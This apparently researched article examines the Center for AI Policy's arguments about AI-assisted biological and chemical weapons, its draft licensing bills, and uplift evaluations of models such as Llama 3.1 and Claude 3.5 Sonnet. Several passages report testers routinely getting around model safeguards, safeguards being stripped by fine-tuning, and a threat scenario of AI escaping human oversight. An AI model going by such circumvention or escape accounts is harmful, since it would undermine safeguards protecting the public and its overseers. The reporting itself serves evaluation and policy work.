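# Jason Green-Lowe and the Center for AI Policy on AI and biological and chemical weapons

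## Who Green-Lowe and CAIP are, and the threat they describe

Jason Green-Lowe is a lawyer who ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy group in Washington, DC. CAIP lobbied Congress for binding safety rules that would apply only to frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. It launched in June 2023 and stopped most of its work two years later, when its money ran out. Its staff argued that advanced AI could cause catastrophes, and the first example in their general statements of the danger is a terrorist who uses an AI model to make a biological weapon.

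### From injury law to AI policy

Green-Lowe graduated from Harvard Law School in 2010 and joined small firms that represent plaintiffs. In *Please Donate to CAIP*, a May 2025 fundraising appeal on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, he wrote that his clients had been "unfairly injured, fired, evicted, or otherwise mistreated". He later helped homeless shelters comply with the federal regulations that come with their funding. He has also built statistical models that predict housing prices, fines and election results, and says this taught him enough about neural networks to explain them to policymakers. He lists no training in biology or chemistry.

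According to his Center for AI Policy (CAIP) staff profile, *Jason Green-Lowe*, he has over a decade of experience as a product safety litigator and nonprofit compliance counselor, and teaches a course on AI governance. Below the biography, CAIP lists dozens of opinion pieces and press statements it credits to him, dating from April 2024 onward. The list includes a commentary on Meta's safety tests of its Llama 3.1 model, but not CAIP's commentary on government tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

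CAIP's launch announcement, *Introducing the Center for AI Policy and we're hiring*, named Thomas Larsen as chief executive and Green-Lowe as legislative director. In it, the founders said they expected that governments would probably have to prevent unsafe AI development for several years. They also said they told policymakers openly that the risk behind their proposals was human extinction, a much larger worry than terrorism. Green-Lowe recalls that the launch team was four volunteers without political experience, most of whom left soon after the first professional hires. He took over as executive director and remained responsible for writing and editing CAIP's draft bill.

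### Two years in Congress

CAIP focused on Congress because, in Green-Lowe's view, no other institution can both overrule very rich companies and make decisions that last. A president can cancel a predecessor's executive order, and Congress can override a state law. CAIP registered as a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that may lobby for particular bills and support candidates but whose donors get no tax deduction.

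By May 2025 Green-Lowe counted 406 meetings with congressional offices and 20 events. Three offices had accepted CAIP's edits to their draft bills, but none of the bills passed. Few of the events seem to have dealt with weapons. The briefings that CAIP names for congressional staff covered education, privacy, the workforce, elections, music and cybersecurity. Green-Lowe explains that CAIP held panels on subjects staffers already cared about as a way to meet them. CAIP's February 2025 exhibition of AI systems in the Rayburn House Office Building was a partial exception. Staffers there tried tools that, by CAIP's description, designed new viruses, among other things.

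It is unclear whether any of this changed policy. In *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, written after CAIP closed, a former employee says of its impact that "we don't really know", and describes an organization built mainly for influence it hoped to have later. Green-Lowe likewise said he expected Congress to act after a disaster or a mass movement, and wanted a finished plan and friendly staffers in place by then.

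### The closure

In his May appeal, Green-Lowe reported about $150,000 in reserve, enough to last until the end of the month, and minimum costs of $133,000 a month for a staff of ten. CAIP also tried to raise between $50,000 and $400,000 on Manifund, a crowdfunding site, for a campaign specifically about weapons. In its proposal, *Support CAIP's 3-month project on reducing chem-bio AI risk*, CAIP reported a total income of $545,000 over the previous twelve months, less than a third of its annual budget. An undated Manifund listing, *Biosecurity*, shows $100 raised toward the $400,000.

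According to a notice on its donation page, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) "ceased most of its active operations as of June 2025" for lack of funding and laid off most of its staff. It still used a small reserve to fund confidential reviews of federal bills and a network of student groups. To restart, CAIP would need about $150,000 a month for at least six months, or $900,000.

Insiders disagree somewhat about why CAIP's funding stopped. Green-Lowe wrote that its reputation among AI safety donors had "quietly plummeted" between 2024 and 2025, and that none of the funders who turned him down gave a specific criticism. A former colleague, who is more critical of CAIP, had heard from people who knew the funding world that its own failings explained much of the trouble. They said it hired too fast, put people in jobs that did not suit them and lacked technical expertise. Staff also disagreed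 about direction, which contributed to the early departure of two founding members. The colleague still thinks funders set the bar for advocacy too high. Neither account includes a funder's view, so the relative importance of these causes is uncertain, but the colleague's report of CAIP's mistakes deserves some extra credence because it comes from a former employee who volunteered it.

There is little public record of Green-Lowe's views since then. The appeal was the first post in a series, *An Activist View of AI Governance*, which argues that effective altruists should pay for more direct political advocacy. The same appeal appeared on LessWrong, a related forum, as Green-Lowe's *Please Donate to CAIP (Post 1 of 7 on AI Governance)*. He also left an undated comment on LessWrong doubting that job losses will push governments to act. Neither the series' theme nor the comment is about weapons,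 so the evidence for his views on that subject comes mostly from what he and CAIP published before the closure.

### Three routes to catastrophe

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) introduces its draft bill, *Model Legislation*, with its most general statement of the threat. It describes catastrophic risks as those that "could kill millions of people or cause civilization to collapse". Terrorists might misuse AI to create biological weapons. AI might upset the international order and bring on all-out war, or it might escape human oversight, slowly or suddenly, and take control of the world's physical and economic resources.

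Green-Lowe's own list, published within weeks of that bill, also begins with bioweapons, followed by "intelligence explosions" (AI that improves AI at a runaway pace) and "gradual disempowerment" (people losing control of their affairs bit by bit). Unlike the bill's list, his omits war, though elsewhere in the post he faults a Senate bill for ignoring the global balance of power.

As an example of how an attack might begin, Green-Lowe says terrorists could soon use AI to generate a protein sequence that would serve as a weapon, then pay a company to mail the material to a throwaway address. The AI developer could keep its model from helping, and the company could practice DNA synthesis screening, which means checking orders for custom genetic material, and the buyers who place them, for signs of danger. CAIP supported both kinds of measures. The example leaves out the laboratory work needed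 to turn the delivered material into a working weapon, and an attacker who cannot do that work gains little from the sequence.

CAIP also had a political reason to emphasize biology. Congress had spent much of two years on two nonbinding reports about AI. Green-Lowe reads them as dismissing existential risk in footnotes and acknowledging catastrophic danger only in a broad statement that terrorists and rogue states should not get AI's help with dangerous weapons. This was the part of CAIP's case that legislators already accepted. In its Manifund bid, CAIP calls chemical and biological risk the "immediate threat" and a field with "ripe opportunities" for bipartisan bills, and it hopes that progress there will make broader regulation of frontier AI more feasible. These political reasons don't count against the claim about terrorists, but they help explain why a group founded over fear of extinction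 made its last big funding pitch about weapons.

Green-Lowe writes that most AI models do not significantly increase these dangers, so the law should cover only the most advanced ones. Legislators then need a way to identify those models, and a common measure is the amount of computation used to train them. The unit is the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation. Training totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, and 10^26 FLOP is ten times as much as 10^25. Training computation is at best a rough guide to what the finished model can do, and it does not specifically measure the model's abilities in biology.

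### Where chemical weapons come in

CAIP and Green-Lowe say little about chemical weapons. CAIP's three routes and Green-Lowe's list both omit them. When they do appear, it is nearly always within the terms "chem-bio" or "CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear).

The Manifund bid is the best test of how much attention CAIP gives to chemical weapons, since its title covers both biological and chemical threats. CAIP warns there that AI will coach terrorists to make "new bioweapons, toxic chemicals, and other weapons of mass destruction", but says little more specific about the chemical threat. Of the four bills it planned to promote, one has "Nucleic Acid" in its name and CAIP describes two others as related to synthetic DNA. A few paragraphs in, CAIP describes the goal as "containing AI-driven bio risk", which leaves out chemical weapons.

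CAIP did once answer a government question about both fields. In October 2024, the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), a federal testing body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked the public how to develop and use chemical and biological AI models responsibly. NIST announced the request in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Issues Request for Information*. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. CAIP responded with recommendations for the government in its *Comment on Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models*, but again grouped the two fields as "chem-bio". Its publication list, *AI safety policy solutions and thought leadership*, has more than ninety titles from September 2024 to June 2025. Apart from that comment, one title mentions a biological danger and none mentions a chemical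 one.

Other advocates distinguished more carefully between chemical and biological weapons. *Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* (Chaudhry and Klein, 2024), a brief for the Future of Life Institute, begins by defining a chemical weapon separately, as a chemical that someone uses intentionally to kill or harm through its toxic properties. CAIP never explains why it emphasizes biology. A plausible reason is that infectious agents, unlike toxic chemicals, can spread from one victim to the next, so they fit better with a mission about events that kill millions. But evidence and remedies for biological weapons do not automatically apply to chemical ones. Screening DNA orders does nothing about chemicals, and a finding that a model helps with virology does not establish whether it helps with toxic compounds.

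### A litigator's view of AI

CAIP proposes regulating AI much as governments regulate cars or medicines. The maker tests the product before selling it, an outsider can check the tests, and if the product proves dangerous, somebody has the power to pull it from the market and the injured can sue. Green-Lowe says litigation showed him how many loopholes can keep a law from producing a just result, and that he tried to keep them out of CAIP's draft bill. He also says compliance work made him dislike red tape, which is why he kept the burdens small.

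The argument for compulsory testing is that it would give outside evaluators more bargaining power. Some AI developers already hire them, but no federal law requires it, so an evaluator who pushes too hard can lose access. Green-Lowe says that companies often offer only a preview version of the model and little time. If the law required an audit, and a government office could block a release when the audit was poor, the developer would need the evaluator's cooperation. CAIP's bill relies on this mechanism. Mandatory audits were also easier to lobby for. Green-Lowe writes that CAIP's lobbyists met "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting" when they raised a ban on superintelligence research, but were invited back when they raised mandatory audits.

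The product safety analogy fits accidents better than deliberate misuse. A product safety case usually concerns an accident, and Green-Lowe says the bill would mostly catch flaws likely to cause accidental harm. A terrorist who uses a model to help build a weapon is misusing a product that may be working as designed. Product safety covers that case only if giving that help counts as a defect in the model. Testers would then need to test the model's safeguards, the training and filters meant to make it refuse or block harmful requests.

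Recall is harder still. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off. With open weights, the developer publishes the model's learned parameters, so anyone can download, run and alter it, and no one can recall the copies. Users can also remove the safeguards. For such a model, the product safety argument depends almost entirely on the test before release.

### What a test would have to measure

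The most important quantity for CAIP's claim about terrorists is uplift, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task with an AI model than with the tools they already had, such as web search. If 20% of people succeed at a task using web search alone, and 30% succeed when they also have the model, the uplift is 10 percentage points, and success is 1.5 times as likely. Both descriptions are correct, but they can leave very different impressions. A rise from 2% to 3% also makes success 1.5 times as likely, but it is an increase of only one percentage point.

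A model's score on a biology test is different, because the model takes the test and nobody has to carry anything out in a laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes one such test, the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio developed with support from an industry body. The test was motivated by the worry that frontier models might enable malicious people to do dangerous virology.

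Suppose a new model raises the top score on a virology exam from 50% to 90%, well above the average specialist. If novices complete a laboratory exercise 20% of the time with either web search or the new model, because clumsy technique causes their failures, the model provides no uplift on that exercise. Conversely, a model with an unchanged score might help people a good deal more by explaining things more patiently.

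CAIP did not make this distinction in its boldest sentence on the subject. It told potential donors in 2025 that frontier models "already meet or exceed human performance on chem-bio lab expertise" and that AI is "able and willing" to coach terrorists. The first claim compares models with people, and the second is about weak safeguards. Both could be true while uplift remained small, if the coaching did not get novices through the practical work. They are still reasons to measure uplift. Anyone who does has to report whether the safeguards were on, because a model that refuses every request gives no uplift until somebody gets around the refusals.

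## What CAIP concluded from tests of Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

In 2024, CAIP twice drew conclusions about weapons from a published safety test of an AI model. Meta ran the first test on its own model, Llama 3.1, which has open weights. The US and British governments ran the second on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights Anthropic keeps private.

### Meta's test of Llama 3.1

Meta released Llama 3.1 on July 23, 2024. Three days later CAIP published *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* (2024), which it lists among Green-Lowe's work. Much of the post covers other matters, such as Meta's vagueness about its training data and the electricity that training consumes. On weapons, Green-Lowe credited Meta with testing voluntarily but complained that, as far as he could tell, it tested only the version it had fine-tuned, or trained further, to behave safely. He noted that researchers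 had stripped the safeguards from Llama 2 for $200, and he saw no evidence that Meta had checked how much Llama 3.1 could help a bioweapons project if someone did the same to it. Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train the model, so CAIP's bill would have required registration and basic tests but not a full license application.

Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), describes an uplift study the company ran on chemical and biological weapons. Teams of two each spent six hours writing a fictitious plan for an attack, from acquiring an agent to delivering it. Some teams had no formal training, and others had some training and practical experience. The control teams used only the internet, while the rest also had Llama 3 with web search, calculation tools and a searchable library of hundreds of scientific papers. Specialists then scored the plans on measures such as scientific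 accuracy and probability of success.

Meta found no significant uplift overall, for either of the two model sizes it tested, or for chemical or biological scenarios separately. The chemical result matters because almost all the later evidence is about biology. Meta concluded that there was a low risk that releasing the models would add to the danger of chemical or biological attacks.

Meta does not say whether the copy of Llama that the teams used still refused dangerous requests. If it did, its refusals alone could explain the result. Green-Lowe was therefore right that Meta had shown no evidence of running the test he wanted, but he had less reason to suppose that it had tested only the safest version.

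Meta also doesn't report the number of teams or their scores, although it reports that a parallel study of cyberattacks had 62 volunteers. It mentions a power analysis, a calculation of how many participants a study needs to detect an effect of a given size, but doesn't state the size it chose. Readers therefore can't tell whether the study would have detected a moderate improvement in the plans.

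Green-Lowe's post does not mention Meta's study comparing Llama with the internet, or its findings.

### What Meta tests now

CAIP wrote about Meta again in February 2025, when the company published a policy on which models would be too dangerous to release. In *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025), CAIP welcomed Meta's admission that some models might be too dangerous, but criticized the policy's wording. A model reached Meta's threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" an attack. CAIP asked whether a model would escape the threshold because a rival model, or a small group of experts, could do the same job. The model also needed "all" the enabling capabilities for an attack, so one that helped with a single important step would not count. The policy covered only misuse by people, not AI agents that might cause a catastrophe themselves.

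The objection to "all" seems right, because an attacker who can manage every step but one needs help only with that one. "Uniquely" is more defensible, since uplift is always measured against what people already have. But if several companies release similar models, each company can point to the others' models, and none will count as unique.

Meta has since revised its policy on all of these points. The second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, sets the threshold at whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario, and adds loss of control as a category of risk. Meta also writes that it typically assesses a version of the model without safeguards, which is close to what Green-Lowe asked for in 2024. There is no sign that CAIP's criticism caused the changes.

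Meta's results have changed too. Its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a deep-reasoning version of its Muse Spark model. Meta could not rule out that the model without safeguards would contribute to a chemical or biological catastrophe, and rated it "high risk" in that form. With refusals and monitoring, the rating fell to "moderate or lower". Meta also excluded refused questions from the biology scores so that refusals would not be mistaken for a lack of knowledge.

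Meta did not test what a malicious user could do by fine-tuning the model, because users have no access to its weights. That is reasonable for a model that stays on Meta's computers, but an open model would need such a test. Open models are not so far behind. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Meta reports 51.9% for Muse Spark Contemplating and 41.6% for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with open weights.

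### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the human experts

Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested the model before its release and published a joint technical report in November. UK AISI withheld its biology findings, so the published biology results come only from US AISI.

US AISI tested the model on five sets of multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of practical research tasks in biology, and compared its answers with those of PhD-level experts. The experts could use outside tools on the cloning and sequence questions, so US AISI gave the model standard sequence-analysis software for those two sets. It plotted the accuracy scores on charts and summarized the comparison in words.

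| Question set | Questions | What it tests | Model compared with experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CloningScenarios | 33 | Multi-step molecular cloning | Significantly weaker, even with software |
| ProtocolQA | 108 | Understanding and correcting laboratory protocols | Significantly weaker |
| SeqQA | 600 | Interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences | Slightly better, with software |
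| FigQA | 181 | Reading figures in biology papers | Significantly weaker |
| TableQA | 244 | Reading tables in biology papers | Similar |

Without the software, the model was significantly worse than the experts on sequences as well.

In its commentary that November, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) reported only the sequence result. It wrote that with tools, the model could match and sometimes exceed human experts, which "could aid malicious actors in manipulating pathogens or engineering harmful biological agents". CAIP left out the three sets on which the model did significantly worse. Two of them, cloning and protocols, are among the three that US AISI thought might be particularly relevant to biological risk. US AISI and UK AISI's official summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, was more balanced. It reported first that the model was significantly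 below experts "in most instances", and then that the model sometimes exceeded them when it had tools.

These tests can't establish that skill with sequences will help attackers, though the worry is reasonable and US AISI and UK AISI both raise the possibility. The tests did not cover knowledge of biological weapons, and a multiple-choice format lets a model score points by eliminating wrong answers. US AISI recommended studies in which people carry out laboratory tasks with a model's help.

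CAIP's argument has another gap. Claude beat the experts on sequences only after US AISI gave it software that anyone, including an attacker, can download. The testers compared Claude with experts, but to measure uplift they would have had to compare people using the software alone with people using both the software and Claude.

### From failed safeguards to a recall

Both institutes also tried to make the model answer requests it should have refused. They report that the safeguards failed in most of US AISI's attempts, which used publicly available methods, and that UK AISI's testers could also routinely get around them. CAIP concluded that dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards were "a terrible combination". It wrote that in any other industry, a product that failed key safety tests would be recalled and its next version significantly delayed.

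"Failing" is CAIP's description. The institutes set no pass mark and warned readers not to treat the results as a sign of whether the model was safe or appropriate for release. They also noted that a company can have protections besides the ones they tested, and that the results could not determine the model's risks on their own.

The institutes added that the weakness was consistent with research on other AI systems, so a recall on these grounds would have covered much of the industry. CAIP might have welcomed such a broad recall, since it asked what risks came from companies that invest less in safety than Anthropic, but that is a far larger proposal than recalling one product. If the government recalled only the models it had tested, companies would have a good reason not to volunteer for testing.

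A recall also depends on how much harm the defect can do. Everyone knows that faulty brakes can cause crashes, but in November 2024 there was no comparable knowledge about Claude. Although its safeguards were clearly weak, the public evidence that it was dangerous in biology was a mixed set of exam results, which made a weak case for a recall. CAIP's more modest request, that Congress formally authorize AISI, did not depend on the model being dangerous.

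### Evidence on whether models help people

More than a year later, Brent and McKelvey (2025) held dialogues with the same two models, Llama 3.1 and the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and with ChatGPT-4o for a RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They report that the models gave accurate guidance on recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA, and conclude that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. They also argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that is hard to put into words. One of their examples is a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive.

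This supports CAIP's suspicion about the information the two models contained. It does not measure uplift, because Brent and McKelvey studied conversations and had no comparison group.

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) had come to nearly the opposite view. They reviewed four earlier studies of whether models help people plan biological attacks. One had no internet-only group for comparison. Two others, with 45 and 100 participants, found no statistically significant uplift. In the fourth, Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but gave too little detail to judge the result. Peppin and colleagues concluded that current models posed no immediate risk, and stressed that information is only an early part of an attack, since the attacker still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill.

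That was a fair reading of limited evidence. But the studies used models from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3, and a small study that finds no significant effect may have missed a real one.

Anthropic was already less confident about its newer models. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter protections to keep the model from helping with CBRN weapons. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that the company could no longer confidently rule out that the model would give uplift to people with a basic scientific background, though it had not shown that the model was dangerous.

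Part of the evidence came from planning trials like Meta's. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon, using either the internet alone or the internet and Claude. Anthropic removed Claude's safeguards for the trials, as Green-Lowe thought Meta should have done with Llama. Participants with Claude 4 models scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors. Claude 4 was newer than Llama 3.1 and the participants had more time, so it is unclear how much of the difference from Meta's result came from removing the safeguards. An earlier Anthropic pilot in a real laboratory, with only eight people, found no uplift.

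Two papers from February 2026 show the same gap between work on a computer and work at the bench. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions and wrote code, with or without AI models. Models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, or about three and a half times. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. On one long-form virology test, the models made no significant difference.

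The other is the largest public trial of its kind in a physical laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a working lab. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to also use frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Participants were given goals but no instructions, and chose their own materials from an inventory. The main measure was whether they finished three tasks that together resemble making a virus, in this case a harmless one, from its genetic sequence.

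Four of the 77 people with AI finished all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). The AI group also got further through the procedures and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

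In 2025, CAIP told donors that frontier models already matched or exceeded people in laboratory expertise. The trial is a fair test of that claim because it used models from about the same time. Those models did very well on biology exams but did not measurably help novices finish the work.

The result does not rule out a substantial effect. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. So few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial was also easier than a real attack in some ways, since the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some tasks. A trained biologist might get more out of the models than a novice, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as a worst case.

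### Anthropic's thresholds in 2026

Models have improved a great deal since that trial, and much of the public information about the risk from newer ones comes from their developers. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with making known weapons and CB-2 for help with making new ones. In June 2026 Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5 between the same two thresholds in July, and in September it concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2.

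Anthropic had meanwhile raised the CB-2 threshold. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz objects that the threshold used to cover models that could significantly help people make new weapons, but now requires a model to substitute for the scarce expertise of world-leading specialists. The criticism is persuasive, since Mythos 5, as Anthropic itself described it in June, would arguably have met the old standard.

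If the model itself can give significant uplift, much more depends on the safeguards than in 2024. Anthropic offers the same underlying model to approved organizations as Mythos and to everyone as Fable, which has extra safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the blocks by about 85% in August because they were stopping too many harmless requests, but continued to bar work such as virology and toxicology. This is closer to ordinary product safety than anything CAIP was responding to in 2024, because the maker disabled a hazardous function before the product went on sale. But Anthropic made both decisions itself, whereas CAIP wanted an outside authority to make the final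 decision.

Outsiders have also questioned the tests behind the CB-2 judgments. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, which assesses Anthropic's public evidence on its September model, found no automated CB-2 test more recent than one from May. In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed but doubted that tests like these would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

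## CAIP's own bill: permits and independent audits

CAIP wanted a government office to make the final decision on whether a developer could release a dangerous model. It described how this would work in model legislation, a complete draft bill that legislators can adopt or adapt. The first version, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, would have set up a large federal licensing system. The second, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, would have given much of the testing to private auditors. CAIP admitted that even the second bill was ambitious by the standards of Congress, but saw it as roughly the minimum needed to give humanity "a reasonable shot at survival".

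CAIP posted the first bill in March 2024 in *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), which tied it to one part of an action plan by Gladstone AI, a company that had consulted government offices, nonprofits and AI labs. In April, Green-Lowe argued for the bill publicly in CAIP's *Release* (2024), saying that private companies lack the incentives to deal fully with the danger, so Congress has to act. Zvi Mowshowitz then went through the bill section by section in *RTFB*, quoting its main definitions and summarizing the rest.

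### Four tiers of concern

By Mowshowitz's account, the 2024 bill would have created an agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, and sorted AI systems into four tiers.

| Tier | Which systems, at first | What the developer would have to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low concern | Under 10^24 FLOP in the final training run | Nothing |
| Medium concern | At least 10^24 FLOP, without meeting the criteria for a higher tier | Register the training plan, then test every month |
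| High concern | A capability that could pose major security risks, or capabilities at or very near the frontier | Get permits for hardware, training, weights and deployment |
| Extremely high concern | For the agency to define within 12 months | Meet deployment rules that the agency would write within 30 months |

Biological weapons appear in the definition of medium-concern systems, which have a small chance of acquiring a capability that could pose major security risks. The drafters give the example of a system that turns out somewhat more powerful, or somewhat less well controlled, than expected, and so might substantially speed up the development of bioweapons, cyberattacks or fully autonomous agents.

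Monthly tests could catch that kind of surprise. Before training, the developer would register who was doing the work, where, for what purpose, and the maximum computation they would use. If the model then reached 80% on any listed benchmark, the developer would have to stop training and report it, and the model would be classified as high concern. For instance, if a model scored 74% in May and 83% in June, the developer would need permits to go any further with it.

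An 80% score would not show that the model could help anyone build a weapon, any more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's exam results did. The threshold is still defensible as a tripwire, because a developer can run a benchmark every month, while a proper uplift trial takes many volunteers and several weeks. The drawback is false alarms, each of which would halt an expensive training run.

### Permits for high-concern models

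The developer of a high-concern model would have needed four government permits: one for its hardware, one to train the model, one to possess the weights and one to deploy, or release, the model. Each permit would have covered a particular hardware cluster, model or set of users, and a substantial change would have required a new application. A randomly selected panel of three people, helped by technical experts, would have scored each application within 60 days.

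The deployment criteria list bioweapons, along with hacking, as a direct catastrophic risk for the panel to weigh. Several other criteria are relevant to weapons. The developer would have to plan how to keep later fine-tuning from making the model more dangerous, and how to monitor the model and shut it down. For the weights permit, the panel would consider protection against theft, which matters because a thief could strip out the safeguards.

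CAIP's drafters did not set a threshold for approving a permit. Mowshowitz complained that a company could gather expensive resources for a new model without knowing what would get it approved. The criteria also did not specify how much help with a bioweapon a model could give before the panel had to refuse a permit. The agency would have had to set that level in its scoring rules.

The strictest weapons test applied to extremely high-concern systems. In writing the rules for them, the agency would consider whether a system was "inherently unable" to assist with weapons of mass destruction. A model that could help but refused to would presumably fail, because someone might get around its refusals. Mowshowitz thought that practically any system powerful enough for this tier would also fail, which would make the tier a ban until researchers found better safety methods. Taken literally, the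 test is too strict, since any model that can explain undergraduate biology could assist a little, so regulators would have had to decide how much help counts.

### What the bill would have required for Llama 3.1

The Center for AI Policy applied the 2024 bill to Llama 3.1, which was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is 38 times the threshold for medium concern, but only 38% of the 10^26 FLOP at which, according to CAIP, a developer would need a full license. Meta would therefore have had to register its training plan and run the benchmark tests, but it could have released the model without a deployment permit.

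This was the minimum Meta would have faced. CAIP did not consider whether Llama 3.1 would have reached 80% on a listed benchmark, which would have moved it up a tier. The high-concern definition also includes systems "at or very near the frontier", and Meta advertised Llama 3.1 as a frontier-level model. A strict regulator might have required permits for that reason alone.

If CAIP classified the model correctly, though, its bill had a gap on the same point over which Green-Lowe had criticized Meta, testing with the safeguards removed. The criterion about later fine-tuning belongs to the deployment permit, which Llama 3.1 would not have needed. The agency could have included a biology exam in the monthly benchmarks, but Mowshowitz's summary of the medium tier mentions no requirement to test a model with its safeguards off. CAIP nevertheless ended its commentary by urging Congress to adopt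 standards like the bill's so that such errors would no longer go unnoticed.

### The 2025 rewrite

The Center for AI Policy (2025) announced the 2025 edition of its bill in April. Green-Lowe describes it as "more Republican-friendly" and says it relies more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy and administrative law. Independent auditors would examine a frontier system and certify that its safeguards were enough to prevent catastrophic outcomes. A new federal office, the Frontier AI Administration, would then review the audit and could demand more safeguards before issuing a deployment permit.

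The government would still make the final decision, but it would need fewer specialists of its own. It would need enough to recognize a bad audit, so Green-Lowe wanted the office to have special powers to recruit technical staff. If developers choose and pay their auditors, they have an incentive to pick lenient ones, and the office's review becomes the main protection. A later proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would have a federal official license and oversee the independent verifiers, according to Rep. Trahan's office (2026).

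Weapons risks are especially hard for private auditors to assess because governments keep some of the relevant knowledge secret. UK AISI would not publish even its biology findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An auditor without access to this knowledge might certify a model that a government specialist would have stopped.

The 2025 bill also dealt with lawsuits after a disaster. Developers, makers of plug-ins and users who contributed to a catastrophe would share joint and several liability, so victims could collect the full damages from any one of them, including the developer, which might be the only one with money after a terrorist attack. The federal government could sue on the public's behalf, and private groups could sue if they had suffered at least $1 billion in tangible damages. Green-Lowe hoped this would push companies to act on risks that only they knew about, even after they had a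 permit.

### Frontier models below the compute line

A license requirement based on training computation gets weaker as training methods improve, because developers can build equally capable models with less computation. A rule that relied only on the 10^26 threshold could eventually miss some frontier models.

The 2024 bill had other ways to catch such models. Its threshold of 10^24 FLOP for medium concern, which Mowshowitz thought was too low, helps when a powerful model takes less computation than expected. A developer that trained a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would still have had to test it every month, and a high score would have triggered the permit requirement. This would have worked only if the agency kept replacing its benchmarks, because models improve quickly and an old, easy test would have sent nearly every medium-concern model into full licensing.

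On the EA Forum in 2025, a commenter objected that CAIP had written a computing threshold of 10^26 into the bill's definition of a frontier model, as if drafting an agency rule rather than a law. The commenter warned that computation might grow until the law covered many harmless models, or algorithms might improve until it missed the most capable ones. Green-Lowe replied by quoting the bill, which lets the administrator modify "any of the technical thresholds" in its definitions and mentions better algorithms as a reason to do so.

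Green-Lowe was right about the text, though the agency would still have to notice the problem and act. The growth the commenter described could come soon. An article on JD Supra, a legal publishing site, cites a projection that around 30 models could exceed 10^26 by 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. California's frontier AI law uses the same threshold, but imposes further duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

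CAIP's 2025 bill instead exempts developers who spend less than $1 billion on training. This spares universities and most startups, but the threshold could be far higher than 10^26 FLOP. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost roughly $140 million. CAIP's announcement does not specify which spending counts. If the law counted only the final run, a developer could use seven times that much compute and remain exempt. If it counted everything a company had ever spent on training, it would probably cover all the largest developers.

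The second interpretation is close to what *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) recommends. The paper argues that frontier AI laws should cover large developers, not particular models or uses. A big company could not then escape regulation by finding a cheaper way to train a powerful model, but a small company with a dangerous model could still escape it.

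### The gap for specialized biology models

Both of CAIP's bills deal poorly with AI models that are only for biology. These models might predict the shape of a protein or propose a new genetic sequence, and they can cost far less to train than a general chatbot.

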